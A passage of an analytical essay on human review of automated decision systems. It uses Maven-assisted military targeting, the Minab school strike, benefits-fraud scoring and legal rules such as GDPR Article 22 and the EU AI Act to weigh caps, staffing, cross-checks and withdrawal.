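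Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. Axios reported that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. An exhausted list, like a daily quota, creates a danger of accepting weaker targets, but there is no public evidence that Central Command did so.

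### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi used records kept by the monitoring group Airwars to make a rough comparison of strikes there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports Shabibi's results, and the third row of the table is derived from the first two.

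| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the increase. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

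The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a difference between the two rates at least this large about one time in four.

Other changes could explain the increase in strikes. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, the Mail & Guardian reported. Maven arrived in December 2017, so it cannot explain most of the increase between 2016 and 2017,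 which was the steepest.

It may still have contributed later. Detection software helps officers find more targets, and looser rules let them strike a larger share of them, so each could have increased the effect of the other. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors played a part and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the methods may have changed partway through the second period. The same page estimates that declared or likely US strikes have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The comparison has at least 104 deaths in only four of those years, which is more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign. It probably includes strikes that researchers are less sure the United States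 carried out.

The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared an Airwars estimate of 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007 with US Africa Command's official count of two. The command had told Amnesty that Amnesty's findings were unlikely to be right because they contradicted other intelligence. The command could see classified evidence that Airwars could not, but it rarely had anyone on the ground who could interview relatives.

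In response to questions about the analysis, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Better detection could plausibly protect civilians, for example by showing a commander that people have entered a building. But Palantir's published reply contained no figures, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. There is no good evidence for the company's claim or for the opposite one.

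The Pentagon could produce much better evidence by recording, for every strike, whether the target came from Maven, how long people reviewed it, and who died. Analysts could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. But outsiders now get less information than before. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and then carried out a record number of strikes.

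### How a school stayed on a target list

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, is the best-documented recent case of a wrong target. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) found from satellite images that the building stood inside the perimeter of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound in 2013 and was later walled off and given separate public entrances. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

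Part of the US government apparently knew this. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019, seven years before the strike. The finding was not shared widely enough among intelligence agencies and military staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know about it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a similar account from one of CNN's sources, who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes to the site but that its findings never reached the target database. It is unclear whether this was the same finding.

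The target record therefore still described the building as part of the base. Two people briefed on the military's early findings told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Kaine's letter attributes that information to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

If CNN's reporting is right, the next failure was senior commanders' decision to bypass warnings in their databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and to approve strikes anyway. Three sources described the warnings, and two of them said commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Analysts had not managed to update all the records in time.

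Re-checking the targets need not have taken long. If comparing a target with recent images takes an hour, 20 analysts could re-check 1,000 targets in a little over six working days. Commanders may have feared losing surprise, and some strikes, such as one on a leader at a known address, could not have been delayed. But commanders could have held back only the targets with outdated records and struck them later. A building would still have been there the following week, though the equipment and people inside might not have been.

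The attack came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. That morning, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Several munitions hit the compound, including the school. The Associated Press reports that Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total at no more than 168. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

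The evidence for each step varies in quality, and a different check could have stopped the strike at each one.

| Step | Evidence | Check that could have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The building became a separate school by 2016 | Satellite images and the school's own website | Compare every target with current public maps |
| An analyst identified the school in 2019 | One anonymous official, repeated in a senator's letter | Make any such finding suspend the target in every database |
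| The target record still showed a military building | Anonymous people briefed on early findings | Set a maximum age for target records |
| Commanders passed over warnings about old records | Three anonymous sources | Block approval until someone has re-verified the record |
| An American missile hit the school | Video, images and a preliminary US finding reported by anonymous officials | Examine a recent image just before launch |

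The first row is established. The evidence that the missile was American is strong, but the identification is not official. Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and outside experts identified a Tomahawk missile in video of the attack. Months later, President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us", and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. The middle rows rely on anonymous sources whom the public cannot question. Their accounts are consistent with one another and with the satellite images, but several of the sources may have relied on the same internal briefing.

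### The unpublished inquiry

NPR reported, in an article carried by Michigan Public, that the military opened a formal investigation in March and expected it to take months. By the summer, investigators had done much of the work, and Central Command was reviewing the findings. Central Command had also created the target and commissioned the inquiry, so it was reviewing criticism of its own staff.

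In July, members of the U.S. Senate demanded the complete, unredacted investigation of the Iran school strike and a plan to prevent a repetition (U.S. Senate, 2026; Stewart and Ali, 2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also expected a full report. Hegseth said the report would be released when the time was right. On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. In 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul less than a month after it happened.

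Some delay is reasonable, because investigators had to interview planners, commanders and crews during a war. But Central Command used the same databases for thousands of later strikes. If the inquiry found a fault in them, other staffs needed to know long before the final report. CNN described the military's initial review as fairly superficial and suggested that a more thorough one would have helped, given the wider gaps in the targeting database.

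### Whether a person made the decision

People approved the strikes on Iran, including the one in Minab, and the US military has long answered concerns about Maven by pointing to human approval. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in 2024 that a person checks every step involving AI. In March 2026 Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

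This answer is probably correct as a description of who had authority. It also fits the reported facts of the Minab strike, where the decisive failures were an old record, a finding that nobody passed on and warnings that commanders bypassed. All of these could have happened with a paper target list. No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school. Nor does any show what Maven displayed about the building or whether its users could have seen the analyst's finding. News reports that blame over-reliance on AI go further than the published evidence allows.

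However, a person's involvement does not guarantee a real review. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after the strike that militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. Central Command could truthfully say that it met this standard in Minab, since analysts, planners and commanders all took part. As far as is publicly known, they all relied on the same record, so each additional approval did little to reveal the mistake.

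On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control. The title of Oliverio's (2026) report on the hearing, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, describes the concern as one of speed. Speed matters here mainly because software has sped up some steps more than others. It can rank and pass on a target in seconds, but somebody still has to find a recent image, ask a source or telephone another agency. As the fast steps get faster, the slow ones look more like delays, and a commander is more tempted to skip them.

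Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". An AI tool that copies current practice can repeat such errors faster. Lewis thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm. One such feature is a warning that a record is too old. If the reports about Minab are right, the military already had that warning, so a useful version would have to block approval, not just advise against it.

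### Cuts to the staff who look for civilian harm

In the year before the war, the Pentagon cut the staff whose job was to question such assumptions. Turse (2026) obtained an unreleased report from the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and cited it in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Before the cuts, it had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies. Central Command's own team for preventing civilian harm reportedly shrank from ten people to one.

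One person working 168 hours a month would have had about 47 seconds for each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month. Ten people would have had nearly eight minutes, still too little for a full check. The team's value would therefore have depended on choosing which targets to examine and questioning the sources and settings behind many targets at once.

The centre had also been updating the military's no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended this work and that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. A current list would have given the targeting staff a second record to compare with the first. If the list's editors had found the school on a public map, the two records would have differed, giving someone a reason to investigate.

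Bryant was among those who lost their jobs, so he has an interest in showing that the centre mattered. One former official called the Minab strike a natural result of the cuts, but the timing supports only part of that claim. The analyst's finding had gone unshared for about six years before the cuts, and the centre had not corrected the record while it was briefly at full strength. The cuts may therefore explain why nobody found the error in the last year before the war, but not how it arose, and even a full staff might have missed it.

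ProPublica reported that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, widened the categories of permitted targets and fired inspectors general. These changes gave officers more freedom to strike and left fewer people to check what they did.

The centre's remaining staff are developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. It could collect local news, satellite images and witness reports about a strike, and show an investigator where they conflict with the military's account. It could also compare every target record with current maps every night, a dull task that people do badly. But if the assistant uses the same database as the targeting staff, it will repeat the database's mistakes and may make them look confirmed.

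The department would need to test the assistant on past strikes where investigators had already established who died, including strikes that the military had wrongly cleared. But according to Turse, the centre scrapped its database of civilian-harm records. Without those records, staff will struggle to measure how many deaths the assistant misses, or to notice when it repeats the same kind of error.

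Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, and that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead the department to restore part of it (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). More staff would help only if they also had access and authority. Officials told Turse that the nine people still at the centre cannot investigate major incidents such as Minab, and Bryant said they see little of operations and have little influence on them.

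## Legal duties, and the decision to limit or withdraw a system

When tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation has to decide whether to keep using the system. The law rules out some choices but leaves most open. The main civil and military rules call for a person who can change the outcome, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

| Rule | What it requires of human review | Status in December 2026 |
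|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Real human involvement in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | In force since 2018, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Access to a person after an automated decision | In force since February 2026 |
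| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person's involvement in high-impact decisions | In force since 2019, later amended |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight and training suited to high-impact uses | In force, with an April 2026 deadline for federal agencies |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the force that weapon systems use | 2023 version in force |
| Duty to take precautions in attack | Everything feasible to verify that a target is military | In force as treaty or customary law |
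| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Human judgment and control over such weapons | Not binding |

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are still allowed if a contract with the person makes them necessary, the person explicitly agrees, or EU or national law allows them with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

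In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. If the court had accepted this argument, a rejected applicant might have had no protection, since the lender could say that its own employee had made the decision and SCHUFA could say that it had made none.

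After this ruling, a caseworker's signature is a weak defence. If caseworkers accept nearly every flag within 90 seconds, a court could find that the score of 83 stopped the cleaner's payments. However, the case concerned a separate scoring company, and the court did not specify how often a person must disagree with the score. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign of a solely automated decision. An agency that took this too literally could reject sound recommendations to make its process look more human. A record of what each caseworker examined would be better evidence than the rate of disagreement.

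The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change from a draft compromise. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations still lay ahead, so the existing article continues to apply.

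### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It exempts systems used only for military purposes. It may also exclude programs that only apply rules written by people, although MiDAS and Robodebt caused harm by applying such rules.

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. An agency could meet much of this with a manual, a warning about automation bias, and buttons to override and stop the system, and still not know whether its caseworkers notice late wages. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists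 to costly studies of whether oversight works, but only the costly studies would measure how often reviewers catch errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A public authority that is already using a system when the duties begin has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided it does not significantly change the system's design. The original Act also contained the 2030 date, but the postponement gives authorities another 16 months to introduce systems that qualify for it.

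Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the changes mainly bought time. The new regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

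Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. Neither text expressly requires the second person to work without knowing the first one's conclusion, so a second colleague looking at the same blurred image may catch little that the first missed. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities have strong reasons to use such systems.

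### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain now lets organisations use software to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Data-protection law would not prevent the cleaner from losing her March payment before anyone had read her claim. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that UK and EU law focus on arrangements that may not achieve the intended results, and that many failures are outside the reviewer's control.

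Under Canada's directive, a federal department must rate a system's impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment before using the system. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must be involved at the two higher ones. In the 2021 wording that Green surveyed, that person had to make the final decision.

The American memorandum covers federal agencies that use AI output as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, whether or not a person reviews the output. Agencies must test the system before using it, monitor it, train the people who use it and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum exempts national security systems. It also does not bind the states, which run unemployment benefits, so it would not have stopped MiDAS.

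### Military duties

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Software that adds targets to a list is not itself a weapon, so a staff could probably adopt it without the tests the directive requires. The boundary is less clear for Maven, because a person's approval there also releases firing orders to artillery units.

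The duty to take precautions applies whatever the software is called. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law that binds every state, and the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in its manual.

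"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A rating of 84 per cent is hard to defend as sufficient verification of the shed if a drone could photograph it in daylight tomorrow, but easier to defend if a rocket launcher is about to fire from the yard. The law sets no daily limit on targets, and a commander with 20 analysts and 1,000 targets might argue that nobody could have checked more. But the staff chose the pace, and if they could have left most of the targets for another day, further checks were feasible. It is unsettled how far the law accepts this reasoning.

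The UN expert group on autonomous weapons was due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026. Its draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it does not apply where staff approve each strike, however brief the approval. Any agreement would bind states only after ratification, so the talks had created no duty in force by December 2026. The UN General Assembly also called for informal discussions in 2026 on military AI in general. Those discussions can include decision support, but they are not binding.

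### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green sorted the 41 policies by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These seven suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

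According to Green, the evidence does not support any of these approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a person in name only, and a right to human review afterwards requires the harmed person to ask for it. Officials with discretion often use it badly. For example, London police officers judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system and instructions to verify it do not reliably solve the problem.

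Green also objects that oversight policies make poor systems acceptable and shift blame to their operators. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the score had made no difference to it. There is no reason to give judges a score that must never change a sentence. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial-recognition match, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

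The evidence about reviewers is less one-sided than Green suggests. In the later Colorado trial, social workers seemed to protect children better when they could see a score. The survey is also unrepresentative, since ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion concern controversial American risk tools. But results vary widely between places, which supports Green's practical conclusion that each agency should have to show that its own reviewers are effective.

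Green would require the agency to first justify in writing why it should use the system at all. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the case for software is weaker when the decision requires more discretion or the software is less trustworthy relative to the stakes. The agency would then test how people work with the system, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and would plan later monitoring. Finally, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report, which the city council discusses at a public meeting before voting.

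Laboratory tests could cheaply rule out the worst designs, but differences between West Point cadets and the public suggest that the results may not apply to professionals. An armed force could not put a secret system to a public vote, but it could seek approval from a legislative committee with clearance. Elected bodies can also approve bad systems, as when Dutch politicians demanded the stricter controls that later ruined families.

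### Other reasons to keep a person, and the cost of delay

Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions. Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons, even if decisions become somewhat less accurate or efficient. A person can take over when a system breaks down, or can slow it down. For example, a rule requiring human approval of every trade would slow automated financial markets. On this view, a caseworker who catches no errors still limits the damage, because the agency can suspend only as many payments as its caseworkers have time to approve.

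Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker who notices that software lacks judgment adds a person, expecting to combine the strengths of both. In practice this creates new problems, such as the person having to stay alert while the software does most of the work. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to set rules for the whole arrangement, including its design, staffing and management.

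Reviewers may serve purposes other than catching errors, but this does not excuse a poor rate of catching them. If the purpose is to slow the system, a published daily limit does this more reliably than a bored caseworker. If the purpose is to give the person affected by a decision a hearing, that person must be able to reach someone who can change it. The agency should state which purposes its reviewers serve and test separately how well they serve each one.

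Slowing decisions down can also do harm. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the reviewers' catch rate, *H* the harm of acting on a wrong recommendation and *D* the harm that the delay does in each case. Review is worth the delay if

e × h × H > D

At the benefits agency, 60 per cent of flags are wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those, so review is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension is more than about 2.4 times as bad as the delay. If only 1 per cent of flags were wrong, a wrongful suspension would have to be more than about 143 times as bad. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay and the correct recommendations they reject. A few days' delay in stopping an overpayment costs the agency a little money, but a delay in approving an operation can leave a patient in pain, and a rocket launcher can fire while an analyst waits for another image.

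### Comparing the options

Each day the agency's system flags 200 of 1,000 claims. Of those flagged, 80 are overpaid and 120 are in order. The system misses another 20 overpayments. Suppose that caseworkers now accept all the correct flags but catch only 70 per cent of the wrong ones, and that an hour-long check of the original sources always shows whether a claim is overpaid. In the last column, a missed overpayment counts as 1 and a wrongful suspension as 9.

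| Option | Claims reviewed per day | Overpayments found | Wrongful suspensions | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue unchanged | 200 flagged | 80 | 36 | 344 |
| Cap the volume and check every claim fully | 160 flagged | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Hire five more caseworkers and check every claim fully | 200 flagged | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Add pay periods to the data and check every claim fully | 140 flagged | 80 | 0 | 20 |
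| Withdraw the system and check random claims fully | 160 unscored | 16 | 0 | 84 |

Continuing unchanged is by far the worst choice, although it finds as many overpayments as any other. The cap looks good partly because caseworkers in the example make no mistakes when checking claims. If they missed 5 per cent of the 96 wrong flags among their 160 claims, about five people a day would wrongly lose their payments. Total harm would rise to 79, only slightly less than under withdrawal.

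An agency has grounds to adopt a system if the system has a legal basis and a named owner, and if there is evidence that reviewers catch at least the minimum share of its errors on an ordinary busy day. The agency should first run the system alongside the old procedure, without letting the output affect anyone, so that staff can compare the two on the same claims before they depend on the software.

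A cap on the number of cases suits a system whose errors reviewers can find when they have enough time. Managers should calculate the cap by dividing reviewers' available hours by the time each check takes. If 20 caseworkers can fully check 160 claims a day, the cap falls to 120 when five of them are ill. The cap has to apply to payment suspensions and strikes as well as reviews, or the cases above it will go ahead unchecked. Excess claims should wait while payments continue, and excess targets should stay unapproved.

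More staff are worth paying for when a cap leaves too much work undone. In the example, five more caseworkers would find 16 more overpayments a day than the cap allows, and a minister can compare their salaries with the money recovered. Hiring more analysts does not help if the bottleneck is the one commander who authorises every strike. Speeding up authorisation would require letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, which is a separate decision with its own risks.

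Narrowing a system's use makes sense when its errors are concentrated in certain cases. The agency could limit its system to claims whose payroll records show the period each payment covers. The targeting staff could use theirs for vehicles in open country but not for buildings in towns. An organisation can also restrict what the system produces. The agency might still use it to select claims but not to draft suspension letters.

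### Why an automated checker can repeat the same error

A second program can check every case quickly and never gets tired, but it can catch only errors that show up in the information it receives. Late wages cause 60 of the agency's 120 wrong flags. Suppose a checker rereads the same payroll totals and catches 90 per cent of the other 60 errors. It stops 54 wrong flags, but none of those caused by late wages, because the totals do show double pay in March. It therefore catches 45 per cent of all the wrong flags. If the developers test it against the same payroll totals, they will count the late-wage flags as correct and report a catch rate of 90 per cent.

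A different prompt or a better model does not supply the missing pay period. Agreement between programs that read the same record is weak evidence that the record is right. Similarly, Yorke's eight configurations sometimes agreed on labels that human coders disputed.

An automated cross-check is worth adding when an error is predictable and the checker can use a separate source. It could use payment dates from employers, or compare every proposed target with current public maps, which showed the school in Minab. A map copied from the military's own database would not qualify as a separate source, because it would repeat the database's mistakes. The checker should be able to hold a case but not approve one, so that its errors cause delays instead of suspensions or strikes. Managers should not shorten human review when the checker finds no conflict, or reviewers may come to rely on it as they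 relied on the first system.

### When to withdraw a system

An organisation should withdraw a system if its basic method is unlawful, as income averaging was in Robodebt. It should also withdraw one if reviewers cannot detect serious errors in time, or if nobody in the organisation can explain and change the rules. Green similarly recommends that organisations improve an algorithm that officials distrust, and stop using it if that fails.

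In less clear cases, the organisation can compare the harm from keeping the system with the harm from withdrawing it. At the benefits agency, withdrawing the system causes a total harm of 84. Keeping it causes a harm of 20 from missed overpayments, plus 9 for each wrongful suspension, so the two options are equal at about seven wrongful suspensions a day. If the agency cannot get below that number by capping, narrowing or repairing the system, it does less harm by turning the system off. Its earlier limit of six a day is just below this number. A targeting staff can withdraw a system from one class of target at a time, starting with those that nobody can verify from a second source.

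Staff need to practise working without the system before they have to do so. Crootof and colleagues describe the case of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer whose captain distrusted its error-prone navigation system and used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. Two helmsmen failed to notice which station was steering, and the ship was in a fatal collision. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version and installing it on its destroyers over the next decade. A benefits agency could run one day a quarter without scores to find out which checks and skills it has lost.

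Turning a system off does not correct the decisions already made with it. Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but some of the people it had wrongly accused waited until 2024 for compensation. An order to withdraw a system should therefore name someone to find and reopen the affected cases, and should halt collection of any disputed debts in the meantime.
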